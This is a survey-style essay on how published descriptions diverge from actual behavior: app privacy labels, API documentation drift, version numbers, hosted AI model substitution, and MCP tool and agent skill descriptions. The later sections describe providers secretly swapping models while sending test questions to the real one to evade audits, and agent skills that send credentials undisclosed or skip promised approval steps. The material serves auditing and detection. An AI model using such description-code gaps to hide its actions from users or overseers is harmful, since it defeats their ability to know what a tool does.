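When an app's privacy policy and label disagree, the policy usually lists more. Khatun and colleagues found that the label left out something in the policy for 23.7% of categories, while the reverse happened for 9.5%. In the games that Silva and colleagues studied, the policies mentioned on average 82% of the data declared on the labels, but the labels listed only 24% of the data in the policies.

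A privacy policy can easily list too much, so a label that omits some of what the policy lists may still be accurate. Developers often write one policy for a website and several apps, and lawyers prefer broad wording. Silva and colleagues found that 65% of the games shared a policy with another game. When they pooled the labels of all the games under each policy, the labels' coverage rose by only nine percentage points, so sharing explains part of the gap but not most of it.

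Sometimes the privacy policy is clearly less reliable than the label. The game developer Berni Mobile states in its policy that it does not collect personal data, but the label for its crossword game declares approximate location and device IDs. Another developer's policy appeared to belong to a different company. Khatun and colleagues state that a disagreement between policy and label doesn't establish that the label is incorrect.

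Silva and colleagues examined the code of about 5,000 games. The games' privacy labels covered 36% of the sensitive data that the code could request, and their privacy policies covered 67%. But the researchers did not test whether any data left the phone. They found that 98% of the games could access location, which seems too high to be the share that actually send it.

### What developers don't know about their own apps

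Much of the data that apps leave off their privacy labels goes to companies other than the developer. *Lalaine* found that third parties received 97% of this data in games and 81% in education apps.

Many of these companies publish guides that tell developers what to enter on Apple's form. The researchers looked for guides to the 30 most popular third-party packages, found 18, and compared them with the traffic. Fourteen were faulty: nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was vague. For example:

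- **Flurry**, an analytics company, received precise location from 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location.
- **AppsFlyer**, which measures advertising, stated that it collected only coarse location. Apps sent it coordinates detailed enough to count as precise under Apple's rules.
- **Facebook** wrote only that it "may" receive various kinds of data. Of 908 apps containing its package, 694 had labels that left out what it collected.

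A conscientious developer who followed the Flurry or AppsFlyer guide could have published a false label as a result.

Some labels omit data that the developer's own code shares, rather than code in a package. OneSignal, a package that delivers notifications, receives extra details about users only if the developer writes code to send them. An app for trade union members sent it Social Security numbers and employee IDs, but its label mentioned neither.

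In other cases, the business whose name is on the app had no part in making it. Appy Pie generates apps automatically for its customers, and *Lalaine* found 15 of these apps falsely labeled "Data Not Collected". One, made for a beauty clinic, sent the user's precise location to Appy Pie.

Developers also misread the forms. *Honesty is the Best Policy* cites research in which developers had trouble identifying which data Apple would consider "linked" to a user or "used to track" one. Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden (2024), in *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?*, blame Google's abstract definition of collection and a shortage of tools. Google sells a service called Checks that helps with the form, but the researchers think its price may deter many developers.

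### How far differing definitions explain the mismatches

Researchers don't always define data collection as the stores do, so some apps fail a study's test while following the store's rules. Khedkar and colleagues compared the labels of 20 Android apps with their code and concluded that the developers of the messaging app Signal under-report the data it collects. But the researchers counted data as collected if the app took it in through a text field, a system function or a permission. Google exempts data that stays on the phone or is sent with end-to-end encryption, so a messaging app could take in a lot of data that its developer doesn't have to declare.

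Definitions may also account for much of Koch and colleagues' total. Excluding every app that sent an undeclared operating system version reduces the total from 276 to 67, about 7% of the apps with labels. The 67 is a minimum, because some of the excluded apps also sent other undeclared data.

The remaining cases are hard to explain by the wording of Apple's form. No reasonable reading of it lets a developer omit precise location that an advertising company receives and keeps. The case of the advertising identifier is nearly as clear, because its purpose is to track people across different companies' apps. Seventy apps sent it without declaring that they used identifiers for tracking. Although the test phone supplied only zeros for the identifier, the label is also for users who allow tracking, and their phones supply the real number.

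Deception is much harder to establish than error. *Lalaine* found 347 developers who gave "App Functionality" as the purpose of data that their apps used for advertising. The researchers suggest that some may have chosen it because users accept it more readily, but they also consider carelessness a likely cause. They also found 169 apps that sent personal data out through the phone's browser. A Brazilian bank's app, for example, opened a page on the bank's site with the user's coordinates in the address, and the page then sent the location to nine domains, some belonging to advertising companies. Apple doesn't require developers to declare data collected while somebody browses the open web. The traffic looks the same whether a developer meant to exploit that exemption or thought it applied.

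## API documentation and how it falls out of date

Many developers publish false privacy labels because they never knew what their apps sent. People who write API documentation, by contrast, usually know the code, and much of what they write is true at first but tends to become false as the code changes.

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions or requests through which other programs use a piece of software. Its documentation states what each function needs, what it returns and how it can fail. *Drift* occurs when an accurate description becomes false because the software changed and the text did not. Other descriptions are wrong from the start. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) found both problems in the comments that programmers write beside their code. The developers of Apache Cordova for Android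 redesigned part of their program in 2012 but did not correct the comment describing it until 2013. In a program that generates QR codes, somebody had copied a comment from a similar line that did a different calculation, so it was never true of the line it was copied to.

Documentation that has fallen out of date still describes an older version of the software, so its date helps a reader interpret it, whereas the copied comment never described any version. It can be hard to tell afterwards which kind of error occurred. In 35 of the corrections that Wen and colleagues examined, a comment had misdescribed the program's logic, and they could not determine whether it was wrong from the start or became wrong later.

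### How a true sentence becomes false

Suppose a library's documentation lists a default timeout of 30 seconds for its file download function. The maintainer lowers the default to 5 seconds so that programs don't hang, corrects the test that expected 30, and publishes the new version without updating the documentation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the code | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
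| Default the test expects | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Default in the documentation | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Downloading a report that takes 12 seconds | Works | Fails |

A programmer who needs that report reads the documentation, sees no reason to set a limit, and gets an error, even though all of the maintainer's tests pass.

Documentation falls out of date because computers run the code and ignore the documentation. A failing test can alert a programmer to a mistake in the code, but nothing fails for the person who writes a false sentence in the documentation. The first person it affects is a developer calling the API, perhaps years later, who may well suspect their own program first. People who write agent skills also see no failure when they leave a tool off their lists. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022)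 describes documentation as going out of date "silently". *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) adds that a passing test suite does not show that a specification and its code agree. In the example, the tests pass because the maintainer remembered to update them.

### How often the text changes with the code

Wen and colleagues measured how often programmers change comments along with code. They used software to sort every edit in the complete histories of 1,500 popular Java projects, about 3.3 million saved changes, by the kind of code it touched. To isolate the effect of each kind of edit, they counted only cases where a programmer made no other kind of edit to the same function. They then checked whether the comments on that function, or on the class (the larger unit of code) containing it, had also changed.

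Between 13% and 20% of code changes came with a comment change. The researchers warn that the rest are not all cases of drift, because many edits leave a comment as true as before. Edits to fixed values, such as the 30 in the example, were among the least likely to come with a comment change, with about 3% accompanied by a change to the function's own comments. In the Bitcoin library bitcoinj, a developer corrected a misspelled setting that had stopped connection timeouts from working, but left the misspelling in a usage example in the comments, so anyone who copied the example would have reintroduced the bug.

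*CCISolver* (2025) still calls this the most extensive study of how code and comments change together, but the study does not show how much harm the mismatches do. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) used a language model to find inconsistent changes and reports that they were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to lead to a change that introduced a bug. Stale comments may mislead programmers into writing bugs, but programmers in a hurry may also both neglect comments and write bugs.

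Tan and colleagues looked for a narrower sign of drift that software can detect with less guesswork. They extracted the names of functions, variables and other code elements from each project's introductory file and wiki. They counted a reference as outdated if the name was in the code when somebody last edited the document but had since disappeared from it.

| | 1,000 most popular GitHub projects | Google's GitHub projects |
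|---|---|---|
| Names in the documentation now outdated | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Projects with at least one outdated name now | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Projects with at least one at some time | 82.3% | 29.7% |

The project percentages leave out projects that the software could not analyze. The current figures also leave out projects whose documents named no code that the software could match. Google's projects may do better because they are typically much smaller.

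The historical figures probably overstate the problem. When developers deleted many files and later restored them, the method counted names as outdated and then as repaired. The researchers found that this explained many of the apparent repairs. In the popular projects, references that were still outdated at the time of the study had been so for an average of 4.7 years. That average covers only the references nobody had fixed. Of the outdated references that did disappear, nearly half were gone within a month.

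Some flags were also mistaken. The researchers reported outdated names to 15 active Google projects. Four responded positively, four replied that the documentation was still correct, and seven had not answered. In one project, an option had disappeared from the code, but some users still needed the instruction to configure their installation. The method also misses any drift that leaves the name in place, so it would not flag the download function.

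### When the code is the side that is wrong

Other researchers have compared documentation and code at a single moment, which finds errors but doesn't show whether they arose because the documentation fell out of date. *Detecting API documentation errors* (Zhong and Su, 2013) describes a tool that looks for code names and code samples in the documentation that don't match the library. The tool found more than 1,000 previously unknown errors in the latest documentation of five widely used libraries, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed many of them. Even actively maintained documentation therefore contains errors, but the count doesn't show how common they are, since documentation for a large library can run to thousands of pages.

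When documentation and code disagree, either one may be wrong. *AURC* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in ten popular codebases and found 224 new defects in the documents and 529 new bugs in the code, some of which could leak sensitive information. Maintainers had accepted 222 patches to code and 76 to documents. In these cases the documentation was often the better guide to what the software should do, but a poor guide to what it did. A maintainer has to decide which side to change, but an overseer who wants to predict behavior should count both kinds of mismatch against the description.

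### Testing specifications against running services

Many web APIs come with an OpenAPI specification, a structured file that lists the requests the API accepts and the replies it returns. A *route* is a combination of an address and a method, such as updating a particular playlist. Because the file is structured, software can break it into separate claims and test them by sending requests.

*OASIS* (Mazhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that tests seven kinds of claims in API specifications by sending requests to the service. To test whether a field is required, for example, the program sends a request that the service accepts, then repeats it without the field. It counts the claim as confirmed if the service rejects the second request and as contradicted if the service accepts it. The researchers tested claims from specifications that various tools had generated for 18 open-source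 services, and compared the program's verdicts with reference specifications of the kind written by developers or earlier researchers. Where the two differed, a person who did not know either answer decided which was correct.

The program and the reference specifications agreed on 6,899 claims and disagreed on 117. The references were wrong in 107 of the disagreements. The person checked 100 of the claims on which they agreed and found both wrong on 3. If that sample is typical, the references were wrong on about 4.5% of the claims they addressed.

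Omissions were much more common. The reference specifications did not cover 3,238 claims. The program counted 2,892 of these as confirmed, but based on the hand checks, about one in eight of those confirmations was probably wrong. The specifications therefore lacked about 2,500 true statements. One specification, for a service called CTFd, left out 79 of the service's 215 routes.

Most API specifications can contain an error even if only a few percent of their claims are wrong. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) reports that an automatic check of more than 1,000 public OpenAPI specifications found some mismatch in almost 99% of them. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, a specification with 100 claims would have a 99% chance of containing at least one error. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether any particular claim is wrong.

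Some errors in API documentation affect more requests than others. *From REST to MCP* (2025) describes software that turned OpenAPI specifications into tools for AI agents. For 18 APIs (23.4%), at least one tool failed because the specification and the service differed. In eight of those cases, the specification's login instructions were missing or incorrect, which can block every request that requires a login.

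API documentation can omit working routes for several reasons. Researchers recording the traffic of Dify, a platform for building AI applications, found working routes that the official reference did not list, including one for managing access keys. According to *APISENSOR* (2026), a core collaborator on Dify acknowledged that the reference had fallen out of sync as the system evolved. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that a missing route may be an oversight, especially in a specification written by hand, or it may be one that outsiders were not meant to reach. In the second case, documenting the route would not fix the security problem.

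### Version numbers as promises

Library maintainers can use version numbers to warn callers about changes without describing them. Under a convention called semantic versioning, a version number has three parts, such as 2.4.1. Maintainers raise the first part (a *major* release) to warn that existing programs may break, and the second (*minor*) or third (*patch*) to promise that they won't. They make no such promise for versions beginning with 0.

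Two studies checked this promise on Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, and came to opposite conclusions. Raemaekers and colleagues (2017) concluded that developers made breaking changes with little regard for the convention. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the study with a new method, first on the original collection and then on one that ran to 2018. They concluded that developers largely kept to it. The share of upgrades with at least one breaking change was:

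| Type of upgrade | Raemaekers and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 36% | 73% | 62% |
| Minor | 36% | 51% | 38% |
| Patch | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| Minor and patch together | 29% | 31% | 20% |

Ochoa and colleagues kept only libraries used outside their own group, which removed most of the original sample. They ignored changes to parts that developers had marked as unstable, and they replaced a detection tool whose development had stopped in 2005. They also handled parallel releases better. The original method compared version 2.4 with 3.0 if 2.4 came out later as a fix for users of the older series.

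These corrections doubled the breakage rate for major releases, so major and minor releases no longer looked alike. They hardly affected the rate of broken promises (the bottom row), which fell from 31% to 20% only when the researchers added the later years. In the larger collection, that rate dropped from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. The semantic versioning rules first appeared in 2009, so many of the early developers may never have promised to follow them.

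Ochoa and colleagues found that 83.4% of upgrades comply with semantic versioning, but that figure includes major releases and versions beginning with 0, which comply even if they contain breaking changes. When versions beginning with 0 are excluded, 99% of the upgrades without breaking changes were minor or patch releases, but so were 93% of the upgrades with them. A minor or patch number, which is meant to signal compatibility, therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. A patch number alone does a little better, at about 1.6. A major number, which is meant to warn of breakage, has a ratio of about 6. As with the privacy labels in the invented store, the admission is much stronger evidence than the denial, here because developers so rarely publish major releases.

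The broken promises do less damage in practice than this suggests, since only 7.9% of the programs that depended on these libraries used anything affected by a breaking change. But the figures cover only changes that stop an existing program from connecting to the new version, such as a deleted function. Cutting the download limit from 30 seconds to 5 would count as fully compatible in both studies.

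### Documentation written by AI

AI models can now write a specification from a service's source code. The OASIS tool, which costs about one cent per route, has a model draft the specification, then has an AI agent send requests to the running service and correct the draft. Averaged over 30 services, 97% of the claims that the researchers could test were true, but they could test only about 58% of the claims.

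The draft made from code alone was already about 96% accurate on testable claims, but it listed only 74% of the fields that appeared in the services' replies. Probing raised that to 98%. For a music server called Koel, the draft listed 1% of the fields, and the finished version listed all of them. Source code often doesn't show what a reply will contain, because a function may simply return a database record.

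*LRASGen* (2025), an earlier tool that reads code without sending requests, listed 2,749 parameters missing from developers' own specifications. Most were nested inside larger pieces of data, so the size of the gap depends partly on whether one expects developers to list them separately. Even so, the results from both tools suggest that AI can reduce omissions, and at a cent per route a developer could regenerate the documentation with every release.

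Documentation generated from code is not an independent check on that code, because it reproduces the code's mistakes as if they were intended. Had the maintainers in Hu and colleagues' study regenerated their documents from the code, they would have erased the evidence of the 529 bugs. The problem gets worse when one AI agent writes the specification, the code and the tests. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) warns that a single misunderstanding can then spread to all three, so that they agree with one another but are all wrong. Some of the developers interviewed had agents check for later drift, but one reported that the command for doing so worked about half the time.

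AI also makes outdated documentation more harmful. *The Spec Growth Engine* argues that a coding agent following a stale specification can produce hundreds of lines a minute that don't fit the real system. A human programmer might have noticed the conflict after writing ten lines.

### One model name, changing behavior

Companies that host AI models also offer them through APIs, where a program sends a request naming a model and gets back an answer. The name is a short self-description, and it can be misleading. The company may update the model but keep the name, which is drift, or it may serve a different model from the one it advertises, which makes the name false from the first request. In either case, the developer's published test results may not apply to the model the caller is using.

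Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to the first problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of skill. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running unedited. Those criticisms undermine the claim that the model got worse, but the name "GPT-4" was still a poor description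 of its behavior, since a customer's program that ran the answers directly would have failed after the change.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines deliberate model substitution. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model or a compressed copy of the advertised one. It could also swap the model for only some requests, chosen at random, or recognize standard test questions and send those to the real model. Customers can't inspect the model because they see only text.

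Newer audits look for statistical differences in that text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how often one such audit raised an alarm:

| What the provider had changed | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the answers are), slightly | 8% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 61% |
| The underlying model | 78% |

A substituted model is about ten times as likely to trigger an alarm as a slight change in temperature, but only 1.3 times as likely as a change in reasoning effort. An alarm is therefore good evidence that something substantial has changed, but weak evidence of substitution unless the customer can rule out a change in effort. The audit also missed 22% of the substitutions.

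*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies a similar idea to relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The researchers recorded a statistical fingerprint of each model from a reference service, then tested whether a relay's answers were consistent with it. Their main test used 16 models from 10 families and included relays that substituted only some of the answers. The audit depends on the reference, so an honest relay may fail if the original company updates its model and the fingerprint changes.

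### What keeps descriptions accurate

The most direct defense against drift is to generate the documentation from the code, so that a change to the code also changes the documentation. A tool can read the download function's default timeout and print "5 seconds" without anyone having to remember to update it. According to *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), earlier research on 500 web APIs found that almost half generated their specifications automatically. But the tool copies only what it can read in the code. If the maintainer wrote "waits up to 30 seconds" in a comment and never updated it, the tool will publish that outdated sentence next to the correct value. It also can't check whether 5 seconds was a sensible choice or a typo.

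Another approach is to run the documentation's examples as tests. Python's doctest tool, for instance, finds examples in documentation, runs them and compares the results with the printed ones. It would catch an example that calls a deleted function, but it doesn't test the surrounding text. If the download example fetches a small file in one second, it passes with either limit, and the test doesn't expose the false sentence above it.

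*Contract tests* check a service's replies against its specification. They would catch a missing field or a changed status code (the number that reports success or a type of error), but they have blind spots. Mazhar and colleagues' program has several of the same ones:

- **Cases nobody triggers.** If no test sends an expired login, nothing checks what the specification says about expired logins.
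- **Reasons.** A service may accept a request and ignore one of its parameters, or refuse it for a reason unrelated to the rule being tested.
- **Failures that look like successes.** Part of Koel reports errors inside replies whose status code means success, so the program misread refusals as acceptances.

Some rules never get into the specification. Mazhar, Wang and Mäntylä (2026), in *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness*, cite a study of 40 APIs in which four out of five had rules linking several parameters, which the OpenAPI format cannot formally express. Their own experiment shows that a faulty specification can also weaken the tests built from it. They introduced faults into the specifications of two systems and ran three testing tools using the altered versions. When they loosened the stated limits on inputs, the quality of requests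 and replies fell sharply but code coverage did not, so a team judging its tests by coverage would have missed the problem.

Less demanding checks can run whenever a developer proposes a change. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023), in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, built a GitHub tool that checks proposed changes for documented names that no longer appear in the code. It warns the developer who is deleting a function, who is also best placed to correct the documentation. A developer who changes only a default value gets no warning, because no name has disappeared.

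## Tool and skill descriptions that AI agents rely on

A programmer who doubts API documentation can read the code or try a call. An AI agent choosing a tool normally has only the description, and it may act before any person has read it, so a false description can lead directly to a wrong action. Several studies from 2026 compared such descriptions with code and found mismatches in 11% to 80% of cases.

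### How an agent chooses a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer publishes an *MCP server*, a program that offers one or more tools, and other people's agents can connect to it. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, trace what happens when a user asks how much Apple earned in the third quarter of 2025:

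1. The agent asks the server what tools it has and receives each tool's name, description and input format.
2. The agent passes these to the model along with the user's question. The model picks a tool that fetches financial statements and fills in the inputs, such as Apple's stock symbol.
3. The agent calls the tool, and the server runs the code.
4. The agent passes the result to the model, which writes the answer.

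The model chooses a tool from its description alone, and nothing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) checks that the description matches the code that runs. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that MCP servers typically run on the user's own computer with broad access to it, and without permission checks like Android's.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool. The tool returns the weather, as its description says, but its code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have a harmless reason, such as making better recommendations later, but an agent told to keep the user's travel plans private would find nothing in the description that gives it a reason to avoid the tool.

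Some real tools in the study lacked a safeguard that their descriptions promised. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. An agent might choose either tool because its description made it seem safer.

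### Seven kinds of inconsistency

Shi and colleagues separate what a tool is for from its side effects, such as saving a file or sending data. By their definition, a tool has a *description-code inconsistency* if:

claimed functions ≠ actual functions, or actual side effects ⊈ disclosed side effects

The symbol ⊈ means that at least one actual side effect is undisclosed. A tool is therefore inconsistent if its description lists a function it doesn't have, but not if the description lists a side effect that never happens.

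The researchers divide inconsistencies into seven types, which they illustrate with a file search tool:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
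| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Undisclosed resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undisclosed change | Search local files by name | Opens the folder to every user of the computer |
| Undisclosed data flow | Search local files by name | Sends the search terms to an outside server |

An ambiguous description can be true, as when a tool that searches files is described as processing them. The researchers still count such descriptions because an agent can't tell from them what the tool will do.

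### How the checker works

To find these inconsistencies in thousands of tools, Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker. It works in four steps:

1. It gathers the code that a tool can reach. Starting from the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, it follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests.
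2. It asks an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description is consistent with the code.
3. It asks the same model separately whether the description is inconsistent with the code.
4. If the two answers differ, even just on the type of inconsistency, it has the model compare the two explanations and decide.

The program asks the model both whether a tool is consistent and whether it is inconsistent, because the wording of a question can sway the model's answer. In a test on 400 tools that people had labeled, the model caught 47% of the inconsistent tools when asked only about consistency. When asked only about inconsistency, it caught all of them, but 21% of its flags were wrong. The full procedure caught 97%, with 4% of its flags wrong.

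DCIChecker reads the code without running it. Running MCP servers at scale is difficult because most published servers don't work without extra setup or repair, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). The largest attempt, MCPZoo, used AI agents to repair servers and got 37,288 of 64,611 into a testable state. Studies that run tools therefore tend to leave out servers that are hard to get working.

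### What the checker found and what it missed

Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language for MCP servers, and 2,170 of the tools had no description. The researchers suggest that some developers don't realize the Python toolkit can take a tool's description from a comment in its code, so they write no comment and the description stays blank.

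DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 tools, or 11.2%. These tools appeared on 775 servers (35%). Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, perhaps because developers described features they intended to build but never did. The three types of undisclosed side effect together made up 24.8%.

Only 183 servers (8%) had three or more flagged tools, but they accounted for 60% of all cases. Some of this concentration is expected because some servers offer many more tools than others. But on servers with several cases, two-thirds of the cases were of that server's most common type, which suggests that developers repeat the same mistake or copy the same template.

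The checker misses more than its 97% detection rate suggests. The labeled sample contained 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. In the full collection, cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so each missed case in the sample represents many more tools than each false alarm. Applying the sample's error rates to the whole collection corrects for this:

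| | Flagged by the checker | Cleared by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Tools in the labeled sample | 200 | 200 |
| Checker's errors in the sample | 8 (4%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Estimated inconsistent tools in the collection | 1,831 | 378 |

By this estimate, about 2,209 tools are inconsistent, or 13% of those audited, and the checker finds 83% of them. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases. The true error rate among cleared tools could plausibly be from 0.8% to 5.7%. That would put the share of inconsistent tools between about 11.5% and 16%, and the detection rate between 68% and 94%.

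On the central estimate, an inconsistent tool is about 160 times as likely to be flagged as a consistent one. A clearance is weaker evidence, since a consistent tool is only about 6 times as likely to be cleared as an inconsistent one. But because 87% of descriptions are accurate to begin with, a clearance still raises the probability that a description is accurate to 97.5%.

### Why one study reports 11% and another 80%

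Li and colleagues examined 10,240 MCP servers with a program that measures how much of each server's code its documentation covers. Fifty-two percent of the servers matched fully, and 13.6% scored below 80%. The second figure is close to the corrected figure of 13% only by coincidence. It is a share of servers rather than tools, and Li and colleagues deliberately ignored overclaiming, the most common type of mismatch in the Fudan University team's study (Shi and colleagues).

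Li and colleagues also took their descriptions from files such as a project's README, an introduction written for people, rather than from the text each tool gives an agent. In one case, the documentation for a stock-trading server omitted its functions for submitting and canceling orders, but an agent might still have seen an accurate description of each function. Shi and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' method and tested it on their own labeled tools, where it caught 90 of the 197 inconsistent ones.

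Wu and colleagues found the highest rate of mismatch. They checked 49,943 skills from the registry for OpenClaw, an agent platform, and in 80% of them the capabilities in the descriptive text differed from those in the code and instructions in at least one way. The average across all the skills was about five differences per skill. Software and an AI model extracted the capabilities from both sources, using the researchers' list of 29, which included deleting files, running commands and sending login details.

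This figure is compatible with the 11% for MCP tools because an MCP tool is a single function, whereas a skill is a whole package, more like a server. The closest MCP figure is therefore the 35% of servers with at least one inconsistent tool.

If each skill is compared on 29 capabilities, an independent 5% chance of a mismatch on each capability would be enough to give 77% of skills at least one mismatch.

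The studies also differ in how they treat omissions. Wu and colleagues count any capability that the description leaves out as a deviation, although skill authors don't have to list everything. For example, a weather skill might read the user's access key for a forecasting service and send it with every request. A person would probably agree that "gets the forecast" describes this skill, but a capability-by-capability comparison would count reading and sending the key as undeclared. The largest group of deviations in the study, with 11,870 cases, is skills sending credentials over a network without disclosing it, and some of these skills may be as ordinary as the weather example.

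The 80% figure therefore shows that descriptions rarely list everything a skill can do, but not that four in five would mislead an agent about a skill's purpose.

For *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers independently labeled the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 259 skills (52%) inconsistent, which falls between the previous figures. Unlike a comparison of capability lists, their method allows one short claim to cover several connected steps in the code.

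| Study | What it counted | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | MCP tools flagged by the checker | 11% (13% after correction) |
| Li and colleagues | MCP servers whose documentation covers less than 80% of the code | 13.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | MCP servers with at least one flagged tool | 35% |
| Meng and colleagues | Popular skills judged inconsistent by people | 52% |
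| Wu and colleagues | Skills with a deviation on any of 29 capabilities | 80% |

The method also affects which error looks more common. Meng and colleagues added 133 packages from a set of security tests to the popular skills and recorded 442 inconsistencies in total. In 218, the skill did not do something it claimed to do, and in 183 it did something that conflicted with the claim. The other 41 (9%) were undeclared behavior, compared with 54% of the deviations that Wu and colleagues found. Pandey and colleagues had also found mostly omissions in the allowed-tools field. Skill authors seem to promise too much in prose and leave a lot out of itemized lists.

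### Oversight or hostile intent

Wu and colleagues attribute 81% of the deviations they classified to developers' oversight and 19% to hostile intent. A third of all deviations received no intent label. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, extracted many of the capabilities and assigned about half of the intent labels, while fixed rules assigned the rest. The three researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company.

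Nobody validated the intent labels, since the human annotators judged only whether the evidence supported each capability. The capability findings are also uncertain. When two other AI models reviewed a sample from 69 skills, one upheld 74% of the findings and the other 48%. Also, 29% of all deviations are declared capabilities in skills that contain no code, so a code analyzer had nothing to check.

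The classification rules could bias the split in either direction. A capability that the author declared but the skill never uses normally counts as an oversight, which raises the innocent share. Most of the hostile labels belong to undeclared capabilities. If all of them do, about 31% of the classified undeclared capabilities are labeled hostile.

Another rule can make skills look more hostile than they are. It labels a deviation as credential theft if the skill accesses credentials and also sends data out, but the analysis doesn't record where the data goes. The weather skill that sends a key to its own forecasting service could therefore be labeled as credential theft. The study supports the view that most mismatches are careless, but the exact split between careless and hostile ones is much less certain.

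### How well other detectors work

Meng and colleagues built a detector that divides a skill's text and code into claims and behaviors, then looks for a counterpart to each. On their 633 labeled skills, it caught 89% of the inconsistent ones, and 87% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. An AI model that was only given the files and asked to report inconsistencies did worse. On the ClawHub skills, it caught 66% of the inconsistent ones, and 72% of its flags were correct.

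The detector was less successful at identifying what was wrong. Only 68% of its individual findings were valid, and they covered 58% of the inconsistencies that reviewers had recorded. It can flag an inconsistent skill for the wrong reason, so a developer would still have to work out what to correct.

A detector designed for a different problem can also miss nearly all inconsistent skills. Meng and colleagues adapted another team's method, which detects security-related behavior beyond what a skill declares. It caught only 2 of the 259 inconsistent ClawHub skills. They could not test the checkers built by Shi and colleagues or by Wu and colleagues because neither was publicly available.

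Popularity is not a reliable substitute for checking a description. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,500 skills on ClawHub, and more than 90% of the highly popular ones failed. The audit also looked for malicious code, unsafe dependencies and dangerous combinations of skills, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often descriptions are wrong. However, human reviewers found inconsistencies in half of ClawHub's most-downloaded skills. The results for MCP servers are somewhat better. Li and colleagues found that severe mismatches largely disappeared among the most popular servers, although smaller ones remained.

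### Whether better descriptions improve agents' choices

A true description can still be of little use to an agent. Hasan and colleagues used an AI model to score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. It found at least one defect in 97.1% of them, and 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Many also left out the tool's limits or didn't explain its inputs or when to use it. Companies' official servers had these problems too.

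The description of one tool, which fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance, calls for either a period or a start and an end, but omits the exact names of the date inputs and the date format. In an example from Hasan and colleagues, an agent asked about the previous March requests several years of prices because the period is the only input it has enough information to use. Another version of the tool gives the names and format of both date inputs, and with it the agent requests only the dates it needs.

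The researchers then had AI models fill the gaps in tool descriptions and tested agents on a set of realistic tasks. The agents' task completion rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they also took 67% more steps and performed worse in 17% of cases. Shorter rewrites could work as well as full ones, and leaving out examples caused no measurable harm. Adding more text is therefore not always worthwhile, because the model has to read every available tool's description before it chooses one.

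In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how descriptions affect an agent's choice between similar tools. They assembled ten groups of five real MCP servers that do much the same job, such as managing files or calendars. In each group they rewrote one server's descriptions, correcting errors and adding missing information, and left the other four unchanged. They also replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that the names could not influence the model. Across 1,000 requests, the model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

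Comparing the results with random choice is a weakness, because the model may already have preferred some of these servers before the rewrite. The researchers also tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones.

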